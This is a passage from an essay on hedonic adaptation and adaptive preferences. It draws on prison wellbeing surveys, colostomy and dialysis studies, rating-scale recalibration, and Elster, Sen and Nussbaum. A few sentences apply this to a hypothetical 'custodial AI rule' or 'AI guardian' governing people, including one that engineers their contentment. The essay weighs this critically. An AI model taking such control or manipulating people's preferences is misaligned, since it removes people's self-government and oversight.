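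The survey listed 39 problems, such as "missing social life". Each man rated how often he had each problem, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and how hard it was to deal with, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Multiplying the two ratings gives a severity score of up to 25, except that a problem he never had scores 0. The table gives average scores for five of the problems, grouped by how much of their minimum term the men had served.

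| Problem | Less than a sixth | A sixth to a third | A third to two thirds | Two thirds or more | Past the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Missing little luxuries | 13.8 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Feeling that the sentence is unfairly long | 17.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Having no control over one's life | 12.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
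| Having to follow other people's rules and orders | 16.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Number of men | 58 | 100 | 86 | 27 | 20 |

Scores are generally lower among men further into their sentences, but only 14 of the 39 problems differed significantly between stages, and nearly all of those differences involved the 20 men who had passed their minimum term. Some men near the end of such sentences live in open prisons, where conditions are easier.

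The complaints about rules and control also fell the least of the five. Men past their minimum term scored 61% lower than the newest prisoners for missing luxuries, but only 29% lower for having to follow other people's rules, and that difference was not statistically significant. The wish for more privacy, which is not in the table, hardly changed. A kind guardian could supply luxuries and family life, so the complaints about rules and control are the most likely to remain under its care.

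Hulley and colleagues warn against reading the columns as changes in the same men over time, because the survey compares different men at one point. The newest prisoners were eight times as likely as those past their minimum term to be serving 20 years or more. They were also more likely to deny the crime (87% compared with 30%). Men may come to admit their guilt as the years pass and then resent the sentence less, or the newer prisoners may have been more resentful because their sentences were longer.

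The survey may have missed the men who coped worst. About 200 of the just over 1,000 men and women who fitted the wider study's criteria had spent time detained in a psychiatric hospital during their sentence, and the survey could not reach those still in hospital. Among the men who answered, feeling suicidal ranked last of the 39 problems and worry about mental health third from last. Male prisoners may also understate such problems because they feel they have to appear to be coping.

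### Coping that changes the person

Earlier researchers had usually taken falling or steady scores to mean that prison does no cumulative harm. They thought a prisoner learns to see his situation differently but remains much the same person, and can return to his old self on release. Hulley and colleagues think many of the men had changed more deeply than this, and that a problem can stop hurting because the person who felt it has changed.

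Many of the men described such a change. One, whom the researchers call Joseph, said prison hardens people until "you become even colder, you become more detached". Another said he no longer wanted to be around people, though he had once been the friend others turned to. A third said he no longer really had feelings for people and no longer felt safe, and he blamed this on the sentence rather than the crime.

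A prisoner's score for missing somebody can fall for different reasons. Suppose a man misses his sister badly in his second year and hardly at all in his fifteenth. She may now visit every week, he may have learned to enjoy her letters and not dwell on her absence, or he may have stopped caring much about her because caring was unbearable. His score falls in all three cases, but in the third it falls because of a further loss.

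The interviews make this interpretation credible, but they don't show how common such changes are or how far prison causes them. The men were about 20 when they were sentenced, and those near the end of their minimum terms were 46 on average when interviewed. Most people change a lot between those ages, and some grow more reserved. Following the same men over time would help, and Hulley and colleagues hoped to survey them again every five years.

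Life after release offers another test, because a man whose old self was only suspended in prison should recover it outside. Liem and Kunst, whose research Hulley and colleagues cite, found that people released after long imprisonment had lasting difficulty trusting others, forming relationships and making decisions. The recently released American fathers had returned to about the level of satisfaction expected of similar men. But they were 28 on average, so few can have served close to 15 years.

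Crewe, Hulley and Wright (2017), in *Swimming with the Tide*, drew on the same project and included interviews with 21 women. They found that people in their first years spent much of their energy fighting the sentence. Later, most turned to what they could still influence, such as their routines, self-control and use of time. Prisoners at this later stage felt more able to shape their lives, and found more meaning in them, than newer prisoners did.

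This is an achievement, but adjusting to prison is different from being happy there. A lifer who keeps his cell tidy, studies for a degree, avoids fights and sleeps well has adjusted about as well as anyone could, but he might still rate his life at 3 out of 10. Johnson and Dobrzanska, quoted by Crewe and colleagues, wrote that lifers "come grudgingly to accept the prison as their involuntary home for life".

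Some of the evidence cited for hedonic adaptation in prison shows only adjustment. Bronsteen and colleagues cite studies finding that prisoners break fewer rules and join more programmes as time passes. A prisoner might do both because he has become happier, or because he has learned that trouble delays his release and classes pass the time. Zamble found that long-term prisoners had withdrawn from most of the social life around them and thought mainly about the future and people outside. They coped by keeping their minds off prison, which suggests that many had not come to like it.

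### Restrictions that cannot be undone

In the English survey, 81% of the newest prisoners were appealing against their conviction or sentence, compared with 5% of men past their minimum term. People may find it easier to accept a restriction once they stop expecting to escape it. If so, a permanent loss could be easier to live with than a temporary one, even though almost anyone would choose the temporary one.

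The clearest example comes from patients with colostomies, in which surgeons bring the large bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, and others can later be reversed. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues predicted that patients with permanent colostomies would adapt better than those who might have theirs reversed. They surveyed patients by post one week, one month and six months after discharge. As predicted, life satisfaction and perceived quality of life rose over time in patients with permanent colostomies, but not in those with temporary ones.

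The researchers suggest that people who expect a problem to end put off learning to live with it. A man who thinks he will have the bag for four months may cancel his holiday and avoid the swimming pool until the operation, while a man who will have it for life has to work out how to travel and swim with it.

The study was small, with 45 patients according to Time, and patients were not randomly assigned to the two operations. Those with permanent colostomies may have had different illnesses and different reasons for relief. Those with temporary ones faced another operation and may have been worried about it. The first questionnaire came after the surgery, so the results cannot show how close either group came to its satisfaction before surgery. The researchers made their prediction in advance, which makes it less likely that they fitted an explanation to a chance result.

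Some patients, by contrast, think a permanent opening would be harder to live with than a temporary one. In *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, an interview study, a patient with a temporary opening said it was easier to bear because things would be back to normal within a month or two. If it were permanent, the patient added, "I would definitely be more down". In the first remark the patient reports a current feeling, but the second is a forecast, and people tend to overestimate how long a bad event will make them unhappy. Another patient could have had an operation to reverse the opening, with no guarantee of success, but preferred to keep it because it had become part of them.

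These accounts can be reconciled with the survey if it matters whether patients have a firm date for the reversal. Someone who is sure of surgery next month has a short wait and little reason to reorganise their life, while someone whose surgeon says it may be possible at some point has to live with both the bag and the uncertainty. To test this, the colostomy study would need to compare patients who have firm dates with those who have vague ones.

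Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tested a similar idea with rules instead of illness. Earlier research had conflicting findings about how people respond to restrictions on their freedom. In some studies, people talked themselves into accepting the restriction (rationalisation). In others, they resented it and wanted the forbidden thing more than before (reactance). Laurin and her colleagues thought the response might depend on whether the restriction was certain.

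Participants in one of the two experiments read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. The researchers presented some restrictions as certain to come into force and identical ones as less than certain. The abstract of *Reactance Versus Rationalization* reports that people who thought a restriction was certain viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and valued the freedom they would lose less. People who thought it was uncertain did the opposite. Laurin's explanation is that fighting a rule makes sense only if there is a chance of beating it, and that a person is otherwise better off giving up.

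The experiment has an advantage over the colostomy study, because participants considered the same restriction and only its certainty differed. But it measured their opinion of a rule, not their satisfaction with their lives. They also gave that opinion before the rule had affected them, and a driver who approves of a lower speed limit on paper may lose patience with it after a month of slower journeys.

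The restrictions on freedom were also small. A lower speed limit adds a few minutes a day to a driver's travel, and she can still campaign or vote to change it. A colostomy is a serious burden, but it leaves the patient free to choose a job, leave a partner or sue the surgeon. Neither study involved people who had permanently lost the power to decide how they live. If the effect extended to such a loss, people would be more content under custodial AI rule partly because they could not end it, and they might come to value self-government less for the same reason.

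Prison studies are a better guide to large restrictions, and they offer little evidence that permanence affects wellbeing. The Dutch remand prisoners did not yet know how their cases would end, and their average wellbeing still rose within eight weeks, so uncertainty does not prevent all improvement. Leigey and Ryder surveyed 18 American men who were serving life without parole and had spent an average of about 30 years in prison. Hulley and colleagues report that these men's worst problems were missing little luxuries, missing their social life and missing somebody, much as among prisoners who could expect release. The men who had served longest ranked their problems in much the same order as the others. After three decades without any realistic hope of release, the men still missed the same things as other prisoners, but they might have been suffering less or just as much, because a ranking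 can stay the same while every score in it falls.

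## Whether a recovered score means a recovered feeling

A person's score in a wellbeing survey depends on how well they are doing and on how they turn that into a number. Economists write this as

r = g(w),

where r is the reported score, w is the person's underlying wellbeing and g is their way of turning wellbeing into a number. A score can rise because w has risen. It can also rise because g has changed, so that the person now gives the same wellbeing a higher number.

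A hypothetical postman rates his life at 8 out of 10. He loses the use of his legs and rates it at 5, and three years later he rates it at 7. If his scale is fixed, so that 10 always means the best life he can imagine, and his wellbeing also runs from 0 to 10, then his wellbeing matches his ratings and he has recovered two thirds of what he lost.

Now suppose that over those three years he has come to use 10 for "the best life open to me now". Let M be the level of wellbeing that he would rate at 10. Then

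r = 10 × w / M.

Just after the injury, M was still 10, so he rated his wellbeing of 5 as a 5. Three years later M has dropped to 7, so he rates the same wellbeing as 10 × 5/7, or about 7. His score has risen by two points although his wellbeing hasn't changed. He would also answer 7 if his wellbeing had risen to 6 and M had dropped to about 8.6, and he would then have recovered a third of the loss.

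The panel studies of disability cannot distinguish these cases. Their fixed-effects models allow for a lifelong habit of giving high numbers, but *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) points out that such models do not correct for changes in how a person uses the scale.

### Recalibration, priorities and the idea of a good life

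Health researchers divide response shift into recalibration, changed priorities and a changed concept of a good life. De Hond and colleagues treat the last two as true changes in a person's subjective quality of life. They note that some researchers regard recalibration, a change in how the person interprets the scale, as measurement error.

If the postman has only recalibrated how he uses the scale, he gives a 7 to a life he would once have given a 5, but he feels no better about it. His score then overstates how much he has recovered.

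A change in priorities can raise his score in a different way. Suppose he rates his physical health at 3 and his family life at 9. If he weights them equally, his overall score is 6. If he comes to give family three quarters of the weight, it rises to 7.5, although neither has improved. This can still be a real gain in satisfaction, because he now cares most about the part of his life that is going well. Outside the questionnaire, he should also be sad less often and less bothered by a morning stuck indoors.

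A changed concept of a good life is harder to classify. The postman may once have thought a good life meant physical work and needing nobody's help, and now think it includes teaching his grandchildren to read, something he had never considered. He may well be more satisfied as a result. But his 8 and his 7 then measure somewhat different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of his loss.

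The distinction is clearer for feelings than for life satisfaction. If a patient starts calling severe pain "moderate", she is still in the same pain. But a man who sincerely decides that he should judge his life against the lives still open to him has done more than relabel it, since he may resent it less. His lower standard counts as measurement error only if his attitude to his life is otherwise unchanged. Whether lowering his standard made him better off is a separate question, discussed in the next section.

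Feelings can also recover without any change in standards. The Replication Index chapter distinguishes changes in people's ideals from the fading of emotions, which tend to respond to changes in circumstances rather than to stable conditions. The postman may stop grieving because his paralysis is no longer new.

Health ratings give a clue about which of these changes happen after disability. If disabled people became more generous with every scale, they should rate their own health higher as their life satisfaction rises. In the studies by de Hond and colleagues and by Pagán-Rodríguez, health ratings did not rise with life satisfaction, which suggests that people still recognise their health as poor but give it less weight. They may still have recalibrated the life satisfaction scale alone.

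A rating of life as a whole can also recover because the loss no longer comes to mind. The Replication Index chapter describes an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave very poor families prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up, but the rise in their satisfaction with their quality of life disappeared within about 28 months. According to the chapter, people judging their whole lives rely on what comes to mind most easily, and they come to think less about their house. People might also come to think less about an ability they have lost. The postman could rate his life a 7 but still answer 2 if an interviewer asked how satisfied he was with getting around town.

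### Re-rating the past

One way to detect recalibration is to ask people to rate their earlier life again. If the postman now judges both periods by the same standard, the difference between his two new ratings should show how much he has lost. Suppose M has dropped to 8.6. He would now rate his old wellbeing of 8 at about 9.3 instead of the 8 he gave it at the time, and the higher rating for the same period would show that his scale had changed.

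The test works only if he remembers the earlier period accurately. If he idealises the years when he could walk, as the accident victims in Brickman's study did, he will also give them a 9, even though his scale hasn't changed.

The ambiguity also arises after improvements. Some diabetic patients who receive a successful kidney and pancreas transplant later rate their life before the operation much lower than they did at the time. They may have realized how ill they had been only once they were healthy, and now think their old rating was too high. Relief may also make them remember the past as worse than it was, or they may want to believe that a dangerous operation was worth it.

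### Vignettes and calibration questions

Anchoring vignettes rely less on memory, because people rate something other than their own past. Each vignette is a short description of an invented person's situation, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose the postman rated three vignettes at 3, 5 and 7 before his injury, and rates the same three at 4, 6 and 8 three years after it. He now seems to rate the same situation one point higher, so his present 7 for himself corresponds to a 6 on his old scale.

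The method requires that people apply the scale to the invented person as they do to themselves, and that everyone understands the vignette the same way. Benjamin and colleagues discuss the economist Angus Deaton's doubts about this. Respondents differ in how well they can imagine the situation, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives. Deaton also proposed checking whether respondents whose situation matches a vignette give that person the same rating as themselves.

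In a study of adaptation, a vignette about disability can also make it hard to tell a change of scale from a change of view. Before his injury, the postman might rate a wheelchair user's life a 3, and afterwards a 6. He may be using the scale differently, or he may have learned that life in a wheelchair is better than he thought. If researchers treat the whole difference as a change of scale, their correction will also remove some of whatever he has learned. A vignette about something unrelated to the injury, such as a quarrel with a neighbour, would avoid this, but it might miss a change in how he rates lives with disabilities.

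Benjamin and colleagues developed a broader method using what they call calibration questions, which ask people to rate things that should look the same to everyone. Some questions used vignettes, for example about a person's ability to remember things. Others used pictures, and respondents rated how dark a circle was or how curved a line was, from 0 to 100. A person who consistently rates the circles darker than others do probably tends to give high numbers in general.

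They model each person's answers as

r = a + b × w,

where w is now the rating that an average respondent would give. A person with a high a gives higher numbers throughout, and a person with a high b spreads their answers over more of the scale. Someone with a = 10 and b = 0.8 would report 66 where the average respondent reports 70, and 42 where the average respondent reports 40.

The main sample was 3,358 American online workers, who each answered 18 calibration questions. Their average ratings of the pictures were weakly correlated with their average ratings of their own wellbeing (0.12). The correlation was stronger for vignettes (0.39), perhaps because vignettes capture more of how people rate lives, or because respondents read their own circumstances into them.

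To check their correction, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. If the correction works, the two answers should agree more closely afterwards. Before correction, people who differed by one standard deviation in actual height differed by an average of 0.49 standard deviations in their ratings. After correction, the figure was 0.85. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The method clearly removes some of the noise that comes from people using scales differently.

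Using picture ratings to adjust wellbeing scores may not remove the error that matters most here. Someone who has lowered his idea of the best possible life has no reason to see circles differently, so his picture ratings would stay the same while his life satisfaction score rose. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. They recommend pictures because everyone sees the same thing, but acknowledge that pictures may miss differences in scale use that are specific to life satisfaction questions.

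Benjamin and colleagues also retested 2,472 people, typically after about seven weeks. About 89% of the variation between people in b persisted, but only 55% of the variation in a. So people's tendency to give high or low numbers changed quite a lot in that time, with no injury to explain it. The study did not follow people through a major loss, and they suggest using corrected scores to study adaptation in future research. Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the work for The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, called it a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

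### Remembered change and change in scores

Researchers can also ask people directly whether their lives have got better or worse. People can then compare the two periods by one standard, without giving a number. If the postman's score rose from 5 to 7 but he said he was no more satisfied than before, he would probably be using the scale differently.

*Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020) made this comparison with 111,894 answers from 20,269 people in the British Household Panel Survey. Each year people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7, then said whether they were more satisfied than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's figures.

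| Change in score since last year | Said "less satisfied" | Said "about the same" | Said "more satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| Stayed the same | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| Rose | 11% | 56% | 33% |

People's memories and scores agreed only about 46% of the time. People whose scores had risen were more likely to say nothing had changed than to say they were more satisfied. This could mean that people's scales change a lot from year to year, but they might also forget how they felt, or hesitate between a 5 and a 6 and choose differently each time.

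Some real changes are also too small to move a person from one number to the next. Prati and Senik argue that if such small changes were the whole explanation, people would report unrecorded declines about as often as unrecorded improvements. Instead, unrecorded improvements made up about 17% of all answers and unrecorded declines about 8%. The direction depended on how satisfied people were. Among those who answered 6 two years running but said their satisfaction had changed, 91% said it had improved. Dissatisfied people more often remembered a decline that their scores did not show.

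People's present mood probably biases their memory. Satisfied people could instead be raising their standards each year as their lives improve, but most research on happiness finds no steady rise over the life course. Prati and Senik, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, the published version of the research, found the same bias in data from Britain, France, Germany and the United States. This weakens the test for people who have adapted. Once the postman is content, he will tend to remember last year as worse than this one, whether or not it was.

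People remember long periods better than this suggests. In 2016, the German Socio-Economic Panel asked people which of nine line graphs showed how their life satisfaction had changed over ten years. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, their choices generally matched the scores they had given, although satisfied people favoured graphs that rose continuously. If most people's scales had drifted far over the decade, the graphs and the scores should have matched less well.

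### Sampling moods during the day

In experience sampling, people report how they feel at random moments during their ordinary lives, so they don't have to remember a year or judge it as a whole. If a patient rates his life highly out of habit, or because he dwells on the good days, his momentary ratings should be lower.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, used this method with people on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood because the kidneys have failed. Most need it three times a week for about three hours at a time, and must keep to a strict diet. The researchers matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random time in each 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. At each beep they rated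 their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at the beeps | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' average mood was 0.13 points lower than the other group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The two groups were also similar in how happy, worried, depressed and angry they felt, and in their life satisfaction. Patients who had been on dialysis for longer were no happier than newer patients, but all of them had been on it for at least three months.

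A rough calculation from the published result puts the patients somewhere between slightly happier than the healthy people and about 0.3 points less happy, so it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally happy. But even a 0.3-point gap is only about a quarter of the drop that healthy people imagined, from 0.83 to −0.38, so most of the misery that outsiders expect was absent from the patients' days.

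The patients' memories were also accurate, which counts against the idea that they exaggerated their happiness when summing up. The healthy people remembered their week as worse than they had reported at the time. Recall may be less accurate for some symptoms, however. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020) compared questionnaires with momentary reports and concluded that patients asked to look back may overstate their fatigue.

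The patients thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease. They imagined a score of 1.16, well above what healthy people reported. If patients overestimate the happiness of a healthy life this much, they may also overestimate how happy they were before they fell ill, and asking them to re-rate the past would then exaggerate their loss.

The sample raises some doubts. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire. Patients answered 72% of the beeps and healthy people 78%. Riis and colleagues found that people who answered less often did not report worse moods, but this cannot show how anyone felt at the moments they missed. A patient asleep or nauseous after treatment could easily leave a beep unanswered. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* collected four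 reports a day for a week from 156 patients, many of whom felt more tired and in lower spirits after a session.

Momentary reports still pass through g. After three years of illness, a patient may call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out but thought it unlikely. In earlier quality-of-life research, some of them had compared how patients and people without an illness rated it. The gap between the two groups' ratings was larger when the points on the scale were defined more precisely. If patients' lower standards explained the gap, clearer definitions should have narrowed it.

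That is a good reason to doubt that recalibration explains everything, but it comes from overall evaluations, not reports of mood. The tiredness ratings are a reason for caution about the mood reports. Patients and healthy people both averaged 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, which is surprising for people with kidney failure. The patients who took part may have been unusually fit, or they may have grown so used to tiredness that they no longer reported it as tiredness. If they judged their tiredness by a new standard, they could have judged their moods by one too.

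The study has no ratings from before the patients fell ill, so it cannot measure any recovery in their wellbeing. It does show that patients with good life satisfaction scores can also have mostly pleasant days. This is better evidence that recovered scores track feelings than another survey of life satisfaction would be.

### Whether scale use is stable enough

Mark Fabian, a wellbeing researcher, argues that these problems are serious enough to make life satisfaction scores unreliable for judging policies. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (2022), he calls it "scale norming" when people answer the same question on a different scale each time. A woman whose life improves every year may keep answering 7 because her idea of a 10 keeps rising. A government that relied on her scores would conclude that nothing it did had helped her. By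 the same reasoning, it could take away something valuable and conclude, once people's scores recovered, that the loss no longer mattered.

Fabian distinguishes scale norming from adaptation, in which the person actually feels better or worse. He objects to dismissing the evidence for scale norming as bad memory, and he designed his own surveys so that forgetting was unlikely to explain the results.

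Defenders of the scores can point to losses after which scores don't recover. According to the Replication Index chapter, life satisfaction stays low while people are unemployed and rises when they find a job. If people automatically adjusted their scales to whatever life they had, the scores of the long-term unemployed should rise even without a job. Scale norming may still happen after some losses and not others. An unemployed man has a reason to keep his old standard because he can hope for another job, but a paralysed man may have no such reason.

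Benjamin and colleagues found that correcting for general differences in how people use rating scales barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income, marriage and unemployment, although it mattered more for anxiety. This is reassuring for comparisons between groups, but the correction does not show whether people change how they use the scale after a loss.

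*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) examines a different assumption, that each step on a scale represents the same amount of wellbeing. Its experiments found only mild departures from equal steps. The researchers then tested how such departures would affect more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. The departures rarely changed whether a factor raised or lowered wellbeing, but the relative sizes of effects were unreliable.

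The share of a loss that someone recovers is a relative size of this kind. Suppose the postman never changes his scale, but for him the step from 7 to 8 is worth 1.5 times as much as the step from 5 to 6 or from 6 to 7. He lost 3.5 units of wellbeing when he fell from 8 to 5 and regained 2 when he returned to 7, so he has recovered 57% of his loss instead of 67%. Fairly mild unevenness in the scale therefore changes the estimate noticeably, and recalibration could change it much more.

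The evidence that people recover is stronger than the evidence for how much they recover. Many people who adapt to an illness or disability probably feel better than they did at their worst, and the dialysis patients' moods make it hard to believe that recovery is only a change in how people use the rating scale. But a finding that disabled people regain half of their lost satisfaction could overstate or understate how much better they feel.

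A better study would begin before the loss. Doctors often know that a patient's kidneys are failing before dialysis starts, so researchers could sample the patient's moods and ask vignette questions then, and repeat both for several years. Many patients already have symptoms before dialysis, so the first readings might come too late to show how they felt when they were well.

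## Adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

A paralysed man who lowers his standard for a good life may feel better as a result. If wellbeing consists in feeling satisfied, or in getting what one wants, he is then better off, even though he got there by wanting less. Utilitarians, who hold that the best policy is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, have usually understood wellbeing in one of these two ways. Since the early 1980s the political theorist Jon Elster, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that satisfaction is a poor guide to how people with few options are doing.

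### Elster's fox

In the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question utilitarianism. If somebody then barred the fox from the vine, a utilitarian would find no loss of welfare, because the fox already thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them, so it is hard to justify excluding him by appealing to that preference.

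Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation. As Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* (2000), he means a change in preferences that happens without the person's control or awareness. Someone who learns from experience that she dislikes city life will probably go on disliking it, whereas someone with adaptive preferences likes the city while he lives there and the country once he has moved. Elster also excludes desires that another person has deliberately planted. Contentment that an AI guardian deliberately produced would therefore count as manipulation in his terms, though it would be as doubtful a justification for the guardian's rule as adaptive contentment.

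Elster contrasts adaptive preferences chiefly with desires that people have deliberately trained in themselves. Suppose two men learn that they cannot have children. One thinks hard about what he wanted from fatherhood and over several years builds a life around teaching, a change he would defend. The other starts remarking on how noisy children are and never connects this with the diagnosis. They may end up equally content, but Elster would call only the first man's new preference autonomous, because he has reflected on it and endorses it. Elster opens his chapter with a similar point from S.-C. Kolm, who writes that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if the fox had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

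Elster also offers a partial test. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. A woman who likes staying at home and could go out whenever she chose passes this test. But failing it doesn't prove that necessity shaped the want. A hillwalker who loses the use of her legs and no longer wants to climb hills fails the test because she can't climb them, but she might have tired of hills anyway.

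Nussbaum finds Elster's suspicion of adaptation too sweeping. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off without it. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people scale such ambitions down to what they can achieve, usually without planning to, and she sees no reason to regret it. Elster treats unfulfillable wants as a sign of autonomy, so a short man who still longs to be a basketball star would count as more autonomous, other things being equal, than one who has given up the wish. She thinks the cases that trouble Elster, such as peasants under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality, are different because those people had a right to what they had stopped wanting or had never wanted.

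### Sen and the survey at Singur

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a paper on how households divide work, food and care, Sen (1987) argues that people without hope have good reason to want little, because hoping for what they cannot get leads to disappointment. A woman who takes pleasure in "small mercies" and limits her desires to what seems possible avoids that disappointment. She may then seem fairly happy although she is still hungry, overworked and ill.

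Sen's account covers people whom Elster's leaves out. The fox had to want the grapes before he could give them up, but a girl who has always seen her brothers eat first may never have expected to eat with them. Her adjustment may also be sensible and conscious, whereas the fox deceives himself. Sen adds that such adjustments help unequal arrangements last, because the people who lose by them come to accept them as legitimate. He therefore warns against treating a lack of protest as evidence that people have no grievances.

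Some researchers had gone further, reporting that a typical woman in rural India, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer for her whole family. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied to her. Sen replies that undernourishment harms her whether or not she thinks in those terms. He also points out that there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in the less developed countries, although women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. With Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women. No satisfaction survey could have revealed this shortfall, because surveys only question the living.

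In another example, which Nussbaum retells, Sen compares what people said about their own health with what he believed their health to be. The answers come from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. By Nussbaum's account, 45.6% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India were especially deprived in both health and nutrition. Sen concluded that they had quietly accepted their deprivation, and that a utilitarian calculation based on their answers would treat this distortion as the truth.

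A gap of 43 percentage points is too large to dismiss as noise. It is good evidence that two groups' descriptions of their health can differ greatly in ways that don't match what is generally known about their circumstances. "Indifferent" health is vaguer and more subjective than illness, so it makes sense that expectations would affect it more.

But the comparison rests on general facts about widows, not on medical examinations of the women who answered, and the widowers may really have been less healthy. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, notes that Indian husbands were on average six years older than their wives and that widowers remarried more often than widows. If this was also true in Bengal in 1944, many of the women would have been widowed fairly young, while illness or poverty may have kept many of the remaining widowers from remarrying.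 Jensen also gives reasons to expect hardship among widows. Most paid rural work was strenuous, and caste norms often discouraged widows from doing it.

We also can't tell from the gap whose answers were distorted. If a quarter of each group was in poor health, the widows understated their ill health by about 22 percentage points and the widowers overstated theirs by about 21. Nussbaum suggests that men who are used to a wife's care may feel unusually discontented after she dies, so some overstatement is plausible.

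The survey also did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that the widows had once expected better health and then stopped. They may have used "ill" only for people who could not get out of bed, or may not have thought it proper to complain to an official. The survey measured their view of their health, not their satisfaction with life. In the European and German panel studies, disabled people kept rating their health as poor even as their life satisfaction recovered. If Sen is right about the widows, they adjusted more deeply than the disabled people did, because the adjustment affected how they saw a fact about their own bodies.

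### Nussbaum's cases from India

Nussbaum met several women in India whose lives fit Sen's description in different ways. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were denied promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma did not see any of this as wrong, but accepted it as how things were and did not waste energy getting upset about it.

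Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were bad and wanted them to stop, but she believed wives had to put up with them. She later left him, and she now helps other women report violence to the police.

Nussbaum talked with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. They had known no other way of life. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not see it as unhealthy or themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also protected their food from flies and washed more often. When she asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now."

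In Nussbaum's view, Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad but did not yet see herself as someone whose rights her husband was violating. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh had to learn both that their situation was bad and that they had a right to a better one. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central human capabilities that includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She tries to limit the paternalism by asking governments to provide real opportunities, which people may decline.

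She finds an early version of the idea in John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women*. Mill wrote that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one" and used the whole of women's education to get one. Elster would class that as manipulation. In practice, a girl may accept less both because she was brought up to and because she has learned from experience not to expect more, and an outsider could not easily tell how much each contributed.

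### The shared argument

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum have different aims, but the same argument against relying on satisfaction can be drawn from all three:

1. Deprivation lowers people's aspirations.
2. People with lower aspirations are more satisfied with the same circumstances.
3. A measure of welfare built on satisfaction therefore shows less deprivation than there is.
4. So satisfaction cannot be the only measure of welfare.

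Suppose everyone needs ten things for a decent life. One woman has three of them and hopes to have four, and another has six and hopes to have all ten. The first has 75% of what she hopes for and the second has 60%. A government that used these percentages to decide whom to help would choose the second woman, even though the first has fewer of the things she needs.

There is some evidence that deprivation lowers aspirations. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a British study of people born in 1970, which found that their aspirations varied with their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But leaving school doesn't always reflect low aspirations, since a girl may leave because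 her family needs her wages and still wish she could stay. Robeyns also cites David Clark, whose review of the evidence from poor countries found only limited support for the claim that people adapt to deprivation.

Deprivation can also make people want something more. Some participants in Laurin's experiments valued a freedom more when they thought they might lose it, and men who had spent 30 years in American prisons still missed luxuries, company and particular people. In Elster's central example, the industrial revolution stirred up discontent that led to social revolutions. These cases are consistent with the argument, which depends only on the claim that deprivation often lowers aspirations.

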